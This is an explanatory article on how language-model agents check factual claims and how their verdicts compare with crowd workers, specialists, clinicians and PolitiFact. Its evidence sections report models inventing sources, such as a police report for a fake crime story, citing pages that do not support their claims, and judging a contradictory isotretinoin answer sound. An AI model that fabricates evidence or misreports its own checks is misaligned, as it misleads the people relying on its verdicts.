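# Language models as fact-checkers: where they outdo human checkers and where people must still review them

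## How a model checks a claim, and how checkers are scored

Fact-checking means using evidence to decide whether a statement is true. Magazines have long employed people to do this before publication, and independent fact-checking organisations do it afterwards, mostly for political speeches and viral posts. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work when connected to a search engine. A verification agent is a language model that takes a claim, looks for evidence with tools such as web search, and returns a verdict with reasons.

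People want such agents mainly because checking by hand takes so long. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, found that a single AI-written research report can hold hundreds of checkable claims, and that a hard one can take a person hours to check. Easier ones take minutes. When Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, judged whether a given document supported a given claim, each example took them about four minutes. At that rate, a report with 300 claims would take twenty hours, not counting the time needed to find the documents. Huang and colleagues picked only 40 claims from each report for their experts to check.

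### From a sentence to a verdict

Checking the claim "The Golden Gate Bridge, opened in 1937, then had the world's longest suspension span" illustrates the whole procedure. The claim is true, but an agent can still make a mistake at any step of checking it.

The agent first splits the text into claims, each a statement that a checker can settle on its own. For example, "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 with what was then the world's longest suspension span" contains two claims, one about the opening date and one about the record at that time. If the agent drops the word "then" when splitting the sentence, the second claim becomes "The Golden Gate Bridge has the world's longest suspension span", which has been false since New York's Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge overtook it in 1964. The agent would flag a correct sentence for an error it had introduced itself.

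Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built a system called Claimify to do this step more carefully. It processes each sentence along with some of the surrounding text. A model first removes anything that nobody could verify, such as the word "magnificent" in "the magnificent Golden Gate Bridge". Next it looks for ambiguity, such as what "it" and "then" refer to in "It then had the longest span". If the surrounding text doesn't make this clear, Claimify drops the sentence instead of guessing. Finally, it writes out separate claims, with square brackets around anything it has inferred, as in "The Golden Gate Bridge had the world's longest suspension span [in 1937]."

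Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify with GPT-4o, a 2024 model well behind today's best, on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. In 99% of cases the extracted claim followed from the original text. Claimify also chose correctly whether to keep or leave out a piece of information about 88% of the time, against 77% for the next best method. Missing context was the harder problem. The researchers reasoned that a missing detail matters only if it changes the outcome, so they wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the two versions got conflicting verdicts for about 11% of Claimify's claims. For another 8%, both versions passed, but the evidence found for the short one did not support the full one.

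A missing date is especially easy to overlook. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, so Claimify may accept it, although nobody can check it without knowing the year. Other splitters make more basic errors. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined the 57 claims that SAFE, an earlier checker, had extracted from one 19-sentence answer. They counted 39 problem cases, including duplicates, tautologies and claims too vague to check.

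The model then searches for evidence. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes a fairly typical agent, which has up to eight rounds and four tools: a web search, two searches of scholarly papers, and a code runner for claims about calculations. Huang and colleagues' agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for background and sends out broad queries. It summarises the documents it finds, then returns to each one with narrow questions about details the summary left out. If it still has too little evidence and the budget allows, it starts another round. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), the agent follows written instructions modelled on the skills of human fact-checkers. These instructions include a ranking of sources by reliability and a compulsory search for counter-evidence. The wording of a query matters, as the bridge example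 shows: a search for "longest suspension bridge" brings up today's record holder, the 1915 Çanakkale Bridge in Turkey, and little about 1937.

Wan and colleagues found that many checkers read only the snippet under a search result, which gives them just 20 to 40 tokens (words or parts of words) of evidence. They often end up undecided when the full page would have settled the claim. Full pages can also mislead a checker. The Golden Gate Bridge's official website, under *facts and figures about the bridge*, gives 4,200 feet for the main span, 6,450 feet for the main and side spans together, and 8,981 feet for the whole bridge with its approaches. Only the main span is relevant to the record. The word "opened" is ambiguous too. According to EBSCO's *Golden Gate Bridge*, pedestrians crossed on May 27, official cars the next day, and regular traffic on May 29. The year is correct whichever date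 is used, but "opened to traffic on May 27" would be wrong.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, give a similar example, the claim "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922." A search turns up pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and a model can easily pick the wrong year. Their agent rated its confidence in each claim before checking it. It got 67% of the claims right where its confidence was middling, compared with 85% where it was high and 80% where it was low. They suggest that half-familiar claims lead to broad, unhelpful queries, while obscure names lead to precise ones.

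Some agents give a verdict of either true or false, and others have more options. The agent in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) answers Right, Wrong or Unknown. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) allowed four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting evidence. The researchers tested this step alone by giving several open models the same prepared evidence for 300 real-world claims, with no searching. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 186 claims right, and a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family got 156, largely because the larger model declined to decide far more often. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, the models still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, since a model can answer from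 memory, but nothing in the supplied evidence supported them.

Finally, the agent reports its verdict, its reasons and its sources, often with quotations. Ordinary software can catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears on the cited page, but it can't confirm that the agent has understood the passage correctly. For example, the official website does contain the words "the world record for the longest bridge span", but quoting them to support a claim about the present day would be misleading.

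### Supported by the source, or true?

Checking whether a cited source supports a claim is different from checking whether the claim is true, but many discussions of AI accuracy confuse the two. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the first attribution and the second factuality; plainer names are source-checking and truth-checking. For example, a report might state that the Golden Gate Bridge has the longest suspension span in the world and cite a 1950 guidebook that makes the same claim. The source supports the claim, but the claim is false. If the report instead correctly stated that the bridge set the record in 1937 but cited a page about its orange paint, the claim would be true but the source wouldn't support it.

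Source-checking is the narrower job because the checker needs only one document, and AI-written reports often fail this check. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports and tested each citation. For the leading models of early 2026, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time. The paper calls this last test "Fact Check", though it compares the claim only with the cited page. Citations were less reliable when models searched more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited page fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Biomedical answers have the same problem. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an audit of 4,649 citations to real papers and trials found that only 37%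 fully supported the claim and another 47% partly supported it.

A checker that only tests whether the cited source supports a claim will miss some errors, though. Huang and colleagues point out that it skips every claim without a citation, and that the cited paper may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. A careful publisher needs to check both the citations and the truth of the claims, because checking truth alone can leave a bad citation in place, and a reader who follows it cannot confirm even a true claim.

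### What the model has in front of it

A model's context is all the text it has available when it answers: its instructions, the earlier conversation, the sources it has opened and its own earlier output. In same-session review, a model writes a report and is then asked to check it in the same conversation, so the context still contains the draft and whatever misreading led to a mistake in it. A fresh context is a new session that holds only the claim and what the model needs to check it. For the bridge, this might be the sentence, the paragraph around it, the date of the text and a search tool, without the 140 earlier verdicts. Starting afresh takes more work, because the agent has to return to the same pages for related claims. Zheng and colleagues counted between 19 and 107 searches per text for checkers that take claims one at a time, and about three for their own agent, which groups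 related claims and keeps notes on the evidence in one shared context. Whether a fresh context also gives better verdicts has to be tested by experiment.

### Which humans?

The "humans" in studies that compare them with models can be very different groups of people. Paid crowd workers do small tasks on online platforms and usually have no training in the subject. Volunteers, such as the Community Notes contributors who write short, sourced corrections to posts on X, choose what to check. Subject experts know the field but may never have worked as fact-checkers. Huang and colleagues, for example, hired PhD students who had published on the topic and paid them about $30 an hour, with full payment only if they passed a hidden test. Professional fact-checkers have a practised method but often no special knowledge of the subject.

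Some studies combine these skills. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged the claims, and senior practitioners settled disputes. Outperforming crowd workers does not show that a model can outperform a magazine's fact-checkers.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an agent checks 200 claims, of which 20 are false or unsupported.

| | Agent flags it | Agent passes it | Total |
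|---|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claim | 15 | 5 (missed errors) | 20 |
| Sound claim | 9 (false alarms) | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right (15 of 24 here, or 62.5%). Recall is the share of errors that the agent caught (15 of 20, or 75%). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 68.2%. F1 drops sharply if either precision or recall is low.

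The agent's verdict is correct for 186 of the 200 claims, an accuracy of 93%, but a checker that passed every claim unread would score 90%. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for the errors and the F1 score for the sound claims. The agent's macro-F1 is 82.1%, compared with 47.4% for the checker that passes everything.

Precision and recall also depend on which class of claim they describe. Huang and colleagues report them for supported claims, and on that basis the agent in the table has a precision of 97.2% (171 of 176), not 62.5%. In their tests, a research agent called GPT-Researcher passed 98.9% of the sound claims, but a third of everything it passed was unsound. SAFE had the opposite fault and flagged more than half of the sound claims. Accuracy, which was 69% for GPT-Researcher and 56% for SAFE, doesn't show which kind of error each one tended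 to make.

Most publishers would rather spend a few minutes on a false alarm than miss an error and print it. Zheng and colleagues therefore report the share of unsupported claims that a checker passes, which would be 25% in the table. On one of their two test sets, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69% of the unsupported claims when working without search. Their much smaller model, which they trained to search, passed 42%.

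### When the person is wrong

Every figure in the table depends on somebody knowing which 20 claims are bad. Often nobody does, so researchers use a person's verdicts as the answer key. They then measure agreement, the share of claims on which two checkers give the same verdict. Suppose the person can choose only "true" or "false" and judges 80% of the claims correctly. A flawless agent would agree with that person on 80% of the claims and appear to get the rest wrong, while an agent that gave all the same verdicts as the person, mistakes included, would score 100%.

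People often disagree about claims, and even specialists make many mistakes in their own fields. In Wilde and colleagues' study, the experts' agreement on whether claims were true was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Much of the disagreement was about how strictly to read a claim, such as how many countries count as "most states". Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI checker had rated false and the experts had rated true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or had found a real ambiguity. For instance, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme expired, although some remained. The review covered only this kind of disagreement, so it could not find false claims that both the AI and the experts had rated true.

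Published test sets have the same weakness. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 examples from 14 of them and found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. There are probably more, since they checked by hand only the 344 examples where models had contradicted the label. After the corrections, one specialised checker fell from second place to fifth. Adding a second annotator does not always help. Huang and colleagues noticed that annotators slightly outside their own field tended to defer to the first annotator, which raised agreement without making the labels more correct.

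One remedy is an audit, in which a person compares the machine's verdict and evidence with the existing verdict and decides which stands. If the audit covers only cases where the two verdicts disagree, it misses the mistakes they share. The other remedy is to plant errors in a text, so that the right answer is known from the start. For example, deleting "then" from the bridge sentence and changing "had" to "has" would plant an error. The choice of errors matters, because an agent that catches crude changes of date may still miss a dropped qualifier. Huang and colleagues therefore modelled their planted errors on mistakes they had seen in real AI-written reports, including misattributed citations, reversed causes and missing qualifiers.

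## Experiments in which people and models check the same claims

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), an automated fact-checker that researchers at Google DeepMind described as "superhuman". SAFE checks each fact in an answer against Google search results. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of crowd workers on about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the verdicts matched 72% of the time, and SAFE cost about a twentieth as much. The researchers then judged a sample of 100 disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76.

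The 76% applies only to disagreements. SAFE and the crowd workers agreed on 72 of every 100 facts. If the sampled disagreements were typical, SAFE was right about roughly 21 of the other 28 and the crowd workers about 7 at most, which would put SAFE at least 14 percentage points ahead. But nobody re-checked the 72 for shared mistakes, and the disagreements were judged by SAFE's own developers, who are less convincing judges than an independent panel would have been.

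Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected to the word "superhuman", saying that SAFE might only be better than an underpaid crowd worker. He compared the label to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. The objection is fair, because the result doesn't show how SAFE compares with a magazine's fact-checkers. A company that would otherwise hire crowd workers can still save a lot of money with SAFE.

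SAFE also has weaknesses. *VERISCORE* (2024), which introduced a rival method, had three annotators compare the claims that each method extracted from 120 passages. The annotators preferred SAFE's claims in only 26 of 360 judgments, and hesitated over 19 of those. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes other mistakes to SAFE reading only search snippets. SAFE sent five queries for each fact, but these often returned the same text. In one case, SAFE wrongly concluded from misleading snippets that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. A simpler checker, which ran one search and read the top five results carefully, got this right and agreed with human annotators more often overall.

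SAFE did much worse on AI-written research reports. In tests by Huang and colleagues, its accuracy was 56%. About 60% of the claims were sound, so accepting every claim would have scored higher. The three other snippet-based checkers in the test also fell short of that, scoring between 52.5% and 58.5%. The scoring rule explains some of SAFE's low score. SAFE judges single facts, but the test asked for a verdict on each whole sentence, and the researchers counted a sentence as rejected if SAFE rejected any fact in it. If SAFE wrongly rejected one sound fact in ten, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject 41% of sound sentences that contain five facts (1 − 0.9⁵).

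### Specialists in their own fields

The same study, *DeepFact*, partly addresses Marcus's objection, because its human checkers were specialists. Each PhD student wrote six research questions in their own field, three AI research systems generated reports from these, and the student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 621 claims from 15 reports, which at three reports per student means only five specialists.

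The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. They had planted errors in 120 of these and confirmed that the other 23 were sound. Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 (60.8%) correctly, although they reported high confidence. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims and how they had made them, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the answers, so there was little doubt about the answers themselves.

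The specialists then audited the verdicts in three rounds, each with a different agent. They changed an existing verdict only if the agent had better evidence. They did not know how good each agent was, and the researchers warned them that both the agents' verdicts and their own contained mistakes. The first agent was SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent running on GPT-4.1. The second was the researchers' own DeepFact-Eval on the same model, and the third was DeepFact-Eval on the stronger GPT-5. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

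Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of one audit, in percentages that match the first round. Converted into numbers of claims, it looks like this:

| Specialist alone | Agent alone | Specialist after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

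The agent alone was right about 104 claims (72.7%), compared with 87 for the specialists alone and 115 (80.4%) for the specialists auditing the agent. Auditing helped because the specialists usually settled disagreements correctly. They accepted the agent's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where only the agent was right, and kept their own verdict in 19 of the 23 where only they were right.

The audit fixed none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong. A specialist who settled every dispute correctly would have reached at most 127 correct claims, or 88.8%. Higher accuracy required agents that found evidence the first agent had missed.

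A further experiment, which replaced the human auditors with agents, supports the same conclusion. When one agent audited another's verdicts, the audited verdicts always scored higher than the originals. It made little difference whether the stronger agent audited the weaker one or the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the available evidence limited the result more than the auditor's skill did. This would also explain why specialists who missed an error on their own could often recognise it once an agent had laid out the proof.

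Models sometimes invent the evidence they cite. In *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models judged Chinese news claims from memory. One claim was an invented story about a butcher in Jilin Province who killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model said the story was not a rumour and cited a police report and confirmation from the local government, but police had found that no such case existed. Fabrication of this kind was the most common fault among the 4,891 flawed explanations in the study. A reviewer who accepts such an explanation without opening the sources may end up further from the truth than before.

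Auditing a claim also took less time than checking it from scratch. The first pass took 65.5% of the specialists' total time on the test set, and the three audits took the rest. The number of claims they had to review fell from 621 in the first pass to 361, 247 and then 182 in the audits. Per claim, the first audit took a little over half as long as the original check, and the later ones took less than a third as long.

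The researchers also calculated what the final accuracy would have been if the specialists had audited only some of the disagreements. If they had audited three quarters in each round, it would have been 89.5%, 1.4 points lower than if they had audited all of them. If they had audited only a quarter, it would have been 76.2%.

### What the 60.8% means

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, whereas only about 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. A checker that rejected every hidden claim unread would have scored 83.9%, better than the specialists alone, the first agent alone, or the two together after the first audit. A suspicious specialist would therefore do better on the hidden claims than one who expected most of the report to be sound, even if both were equally good at checking.

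The specialists' result is still worrying. They misjudged 56 of the hidden claims, about four in ten. Only 23 of the hidden claims were sound, so at most 23 of the mistakes were false alarms. The specialists therefore passed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, or 28% to 47%, even though they knew the field and had money at stake. This does not show that specialists misjudge four in ten ordinary claims.

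The mixture also makes the improvement harder to interpret. Three rounds of objections from agents may have made the specialists more suspicious in general, which would have raised their scores on these claims anyway. They were also checking some claims for the second, third or fourth time. The experiment compared their verdicts only with their own earlier ones, so it can't separate the agents' help from the benefit of rechecking a claim.

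DeepFact-Eval judged 83.4% of the test set's 621 claims correctly with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The specialists' 60.8% covers only the 143 hidden claims, so it should be compared with the first agent's 72.7% on the same claims rather than with these figures. DeepFact-Eval didn't score well just by rejecting claims, since with GPT-4.1 it passed 88% of those labelled as sound.

However, those labels partly reflect DeepFact-Eval's own judgments, because it was the agent used in the second and third audits. Whenever a specialist changed a label because of its output, it was later marked correct for agreeing with the new label, even if the change was wrong. SAFE and GPT-Researcher had no such influence on the labels. The planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers had set those answers in advance.

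Older test sets that DeepFact-Eval had no part in making provide a better test of it. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, it matched 84.6% of the labels. Experts then reviewed the 29 disagreements, and the researchers raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7%, which means they attributed 19 of the 29 to faulty or debatable labels. For example, SciFact labels the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer" as true, based on one Swedish study of common variants. The agent rejected the claim because geneticists consider CHEK2 a moderate-risk gene for breast cancer.

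On Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers, the same procedure raised its score from 82% to 93%. However, the experts reviewed only disagreements, so they could raise the score but not lower it.

### The price of a check

Checking one claim at a time with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim at December 2025 prices, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Building the full collection of 944 claims, with all its audits, took people over 400 hours. That is about 25 minutes per claim, or roughly $13 at the specialists' average rate of $30 an hour.

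Huang and colleagues also tried a cheaper version of their agent, which checks related claims together. All the agents in this table used GPT-4.1:

| Agent | Accuracy | Share of sound claims passed | Share of passed claims that were sound | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 5 | 77.9% | 88.2% | 78.5% | $0.30 |
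| DeepFact-Eval, groups of 10 | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |

Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost by 82% and lowered accuracy by about seven points. The researchers call this loss minor, but it would be serious for a publisher because it consists entirely of missed errors. The agent passed as many sound claims as before, but the share of unsound claims it let through nearly doubled, from a little over a fifth to about two fifths. It's unclear whether putting several claims in one context caused this, because the agent also read less than a fifth as much text per claim and may have found less evidence. Spending more doesn't always improve accuracy. A deeper search setting raised GPT-Researcher's cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim, and its accuracy slipped to 68.3%.

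### When people mark the model's work

Other researchers have asked people to judge claims that a model had already checked, to see whether its verdicts were correct. The results range from excellent to very poor, and much of the difference comes from where the model had to look for evidence.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, had three models decide whether YouTube videos supported the claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited them for. The models worked from each video's transcript, title, description and upload date. One human annotator judged 101 of the claims and found 46 of them unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash had flagged all 46, with five false alarms. GPT-5.2 had missed one and Grok 4.1 Fast seven.

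A second annotator, working on a different sample, was more lenient and accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think these were mostly borderline cases of overstatement. The judge's strictness matters a great deal here. Across all 11,943 pairs of claims and videos, different models judged between 3.7% and 18.7% unsupported.

Gemini 3 Flash's perfect record is also uncertain because it rests on only about 50 claims. The researchers chose a sample in which the model had passed about half of the claims, and none of those it passed contained an error. A true error rate of up to about 6% would be statistically consistent with that result. The models passed at least four fifths of the full collection, so a 6% rate there would mean several hundred missed errors.

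In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) examined VeriScore, a checker that searches the open web and that annotators had preferred to SAFE for extracting claims. Two of the researchers judged 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

A video transcript is finite, so a checker can search all of it and establish that the video's words do not support a claim. When a web search finds nothing, the claim may be false or the search may only have been poor, and VeriScore gives both cases the same label. The result also depends on the choice of source. When Amatya and colleagues re-checked claims about people's lives against each person's Wikipedia article, the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that a web search had supported.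 If a checker that searches the web labels a claim "unsupported", an editor should check the claim again.

A model can also accept too many claims. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), people and a language model judged whether numbers in AI-written papers were traceable to the evidence supplied. Of the 129 numbers in this test, 94 were traceable, and the model accepted 97% of those. But only about 89% of the numbers it accepted were traceable, so it must also have accepted about 11 of the 35 untraceable numbers, nearly a third. A second, stricter automatic checker accepted only about half of the traceable numbers, but when both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. A person could then concentrate on the numbers that only one of them had accepted.

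The worst result comes from *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026), which tested mostly small open models on health claims. Two biotechnology students reviewed 100 of the models' answers. They agreed on whether the verdict was correct for 69 answers, and judged it correct in only 13 of these (19%). However, their agreement was not far above chance. Similar models had averaged between 41% and 50% when measured against the existing labels, so the students' judgments and the labels can't both be reliable.

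Deka and Singh's other tests suggest that finding the evidence was harder for the models than judging a claim against it. Some models searched PubMed, a database of medical research. Where the researchers knew which paper a claim came from, that paper appeared among the top ten results only 22% of the time. Models that gave only a verdict averaged a macro-F1 of 34% with these search results, hardly better than with no evidence, and 65% when the researchers gave them the right evidence.

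### Medical records and medical studies

Medicine offers some of the largest comparisons between people and models, because hospitals and medical researchers routinely check facts against documents. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) split summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays into 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a pool of 25 compared each statement with the patient's records, which took 1,618 hours in all, or about two and a half minutes per judgment. The researchers' system did the same with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. For example, it flagged a statement that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock, since the nursing notes showed that they had done it for a procedure.

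On whole sentences, the system agreed with the clinicians' consensus 92.7% of the time, while clinicians agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. On single claims, the two rates were almost level, at 88.8% and 88.5%. The researchers concluded that the system "exceeds the average clinician's ability" at this task, but they compared its rate on sentences (92.7%) with the clinicians' rate on single claims (88.5%).

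Even these pairs of figures favor the system, because agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with another fallible person. If two clinicians are each right 94% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes, they will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²). Clinicians who agree with each other on 88.5% of single claims could therefore each be about 94% accurate, well above the system's 88.8%. The same calculation for sentences gives about 92%, about the same as the system. These estimates are rough because the clinicians chose between three verdicts and probably shared some mistakes, but the data don't show that the system was better than the average clinician.

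The clinicians also agreed much more readily on which statements were right than on which were wrong. When at least one of them had marked a statement "not supported", their agreement fell to between 31% and 34%, hardly better than chance. A high overall score on this material mostly reflects the many statements that everybody accepts.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a fairer comparison, in which the models and the person were judged against the same standard. Seven physicians voted on whether hospital summaries included certain key facts. A panel of language models, which also decided by majority vote, reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81 with the physicians' majority, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. This compares a panel with an individual, but a hospital can run several models far more easily than it can assemble several doctors. The task was also narrower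 than fact-checking, since the models only had to look for facts that clinicians had already picked out.

Like Huang and colleagues, other medical teams have tested people and models together. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, people who searched eye patients' records by hand were 82.3% accurate. An AI tool alone reached 96.5% on simple items such as the date of an operation and 92.6% on harder ones such as complications. People using the tool reached 97.1% overall. When the tool and the first human reviewer disagreed about complications after surgery, the tool was right 78% of the time, close to SAFE's 76%. In *DeepFact*'s first audit, the agent was right in 40 of 63 disagreements, or 63%. In all three cases, people who always sided with the machine in a disagreement would correct more errors than they introduced, but they would still introduce many.

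*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* reports a similar gain. People filled in 142 of 207 items correctly by hand (about 68%) and 185 with AI assistance (89%).

The gain was much smaller in a larger trial of data extraction, the job of copying results and other details from published studies into a systematic review. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction done entirely by people with extraction done by a version of Claude and verified by a person, side by side on 63 studies. Accuracy was 89.0% for people alone and 91.0% with Claude, and major error rates were nearly the same, at 2.7% and 2.5%. The people in this trial were already more accurate than the record-searchers in the other two studies, which left less room for improvement. The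 clearer benefit was the time saved, a median of 41 minutes per study.

Results were worse in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics. AI-assisted extraction was 73% accurate on average. The data extracted from every study contained at least one mistake, and about a quarter of the cost figures were wrong.

Some of these results are dated because Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind the models of late 2026. The protocol *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a new comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 clinical trials. Like SAFE's inventors, the team plans to look up the right answer only where the two methods disagree.

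In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) had three pharmacists and two models check 20 statements about medicines, half of them false. GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the pharmacists on all 20, and OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model, did so on 19. The statements were clear-cut; one concerned whether doctors use the migraine drug sumatriptan to treat dizziness.

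The researchers also invented a 23-year-old patient who thought she might be pregnant while taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can seriously harm a foetus. GPT-4o wrote her an answer and then checked it in 42 seconds, while the pharmacists needed 18 minutes on average. It found 13 claims and judged them all true. But it had told her in one part of the answer to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test, and in the conclusion to stop immediately. When the researchers used a separate prompt to ask GPT-4o to look for contradictions, it missed this one. The pharmacists, who had read the answer with the patient's safety in mind, said that she should stop without waiting for a test.

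## Tests against the verdicts of professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers have published verdicts for years, giving researchers a large, inexpensive set of rated claims for testing language models. Researchers give a model one of these claims and check whether its rating matches the professionals' rating. Many use PolitiFact, a non-profit American site that has rated political statements since 2007.

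A weakness of this design is that the fact-checkers' verdicts are already online. A model with a search engine may find PolitiFact's article about the claim and repeat its verdict, and a model without one may have been trained on the article. Neither would help a magazine check a new article, since nobody has rated its claims yet.

The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement. PolitiFact has six: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False, and Pants on Fire, for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. It gave Pants on Fire to the claim that a video showed Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic", but only False to the claim that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland. A model that swapped these two ratings would be marked wrong on both, though its users would still learn that both claims are false.

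### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's archive

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims spanning 18 years. Each claim went to the model in a fresh context, with the name of the person or the type of post it came from. The model could choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information".

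The researchers first tested the models from memory, or with built-in web search where a model had it. They then repeated the test with what they call curated context. An older model had summarised 24,451 PolitiFact articles, and for each claim, software picked out the summaries that most resembled it, usually six. This table shows the macro-F1 scores of some of the models, averaged over the six ratings:

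| Model | Memory only | Web search | Six summaries | Summaries and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 76% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23% | 57% | 89% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 27% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29% | 25% | 88% | 88% |
| o1 | 38% | not tested | 91% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | not tested | 38% | not tested |

From memory, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating for 27% of the claims, less than the 31% it would have matched by answering "False" every time. That comparison is a little harsh, because "not enough information" counted as a miss. Always answering "False" would also have given a macro-F1 of only 8%, so GPT-4o did know something about the claims.

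Much of the difficulty comes from the six-point scale. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 rated nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims correctly when the ratings were reduced to true and false. On the full scale, it correctly rated only 10% of the True claims and 47% of the Mostly True ones. The usual scores count all errors equally, whether a model rates a Half True claim Mostly True or a Pants on Fire claim True. GPT-4o's 27% therefore doesn't mean that its ratings were far off for the other 73%.

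Models that reason at length before they answer did only slightly better from memory, by six percentage points of macro-F1 on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash.

All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far better, so the exact scores from memory are out of date. But checking from memory is still risky. Without search, even the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the errors in one of Zheng and colleagues' test sets.

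### What web search added

DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate. That is true on average, but the results differed sharply between OpenAI's and Google's models. Search nearly tripled GPT-4o's macro-F1 and more than doubled GPT-4o mini's, while both Gemini models did slightly worse with it.

One possible reason is that Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly used the search results. It gave a link in only 14 of more than 6,000 answers, whereas GPT-4o gave at least one in 64% of its answers. A model can use a page without linking to it, so the missing links don't prove that Gemini ignored the results, but its scores are consistent with this explanation.

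GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim in 46% of all its answers, and in 72% of the answers that included any link. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from finding the published verdict. GPT-4o still failed to match PolitiFact's rating for 23% of the claims, although an article with the answer was online for every one of them.

Search could also lower a model's score. Given the six summaries, GPT-4o mini scored 89%, but the version that could also search scored 81%. OpenAI supplied the search versions as separate models, so search may not account for the whole difference.

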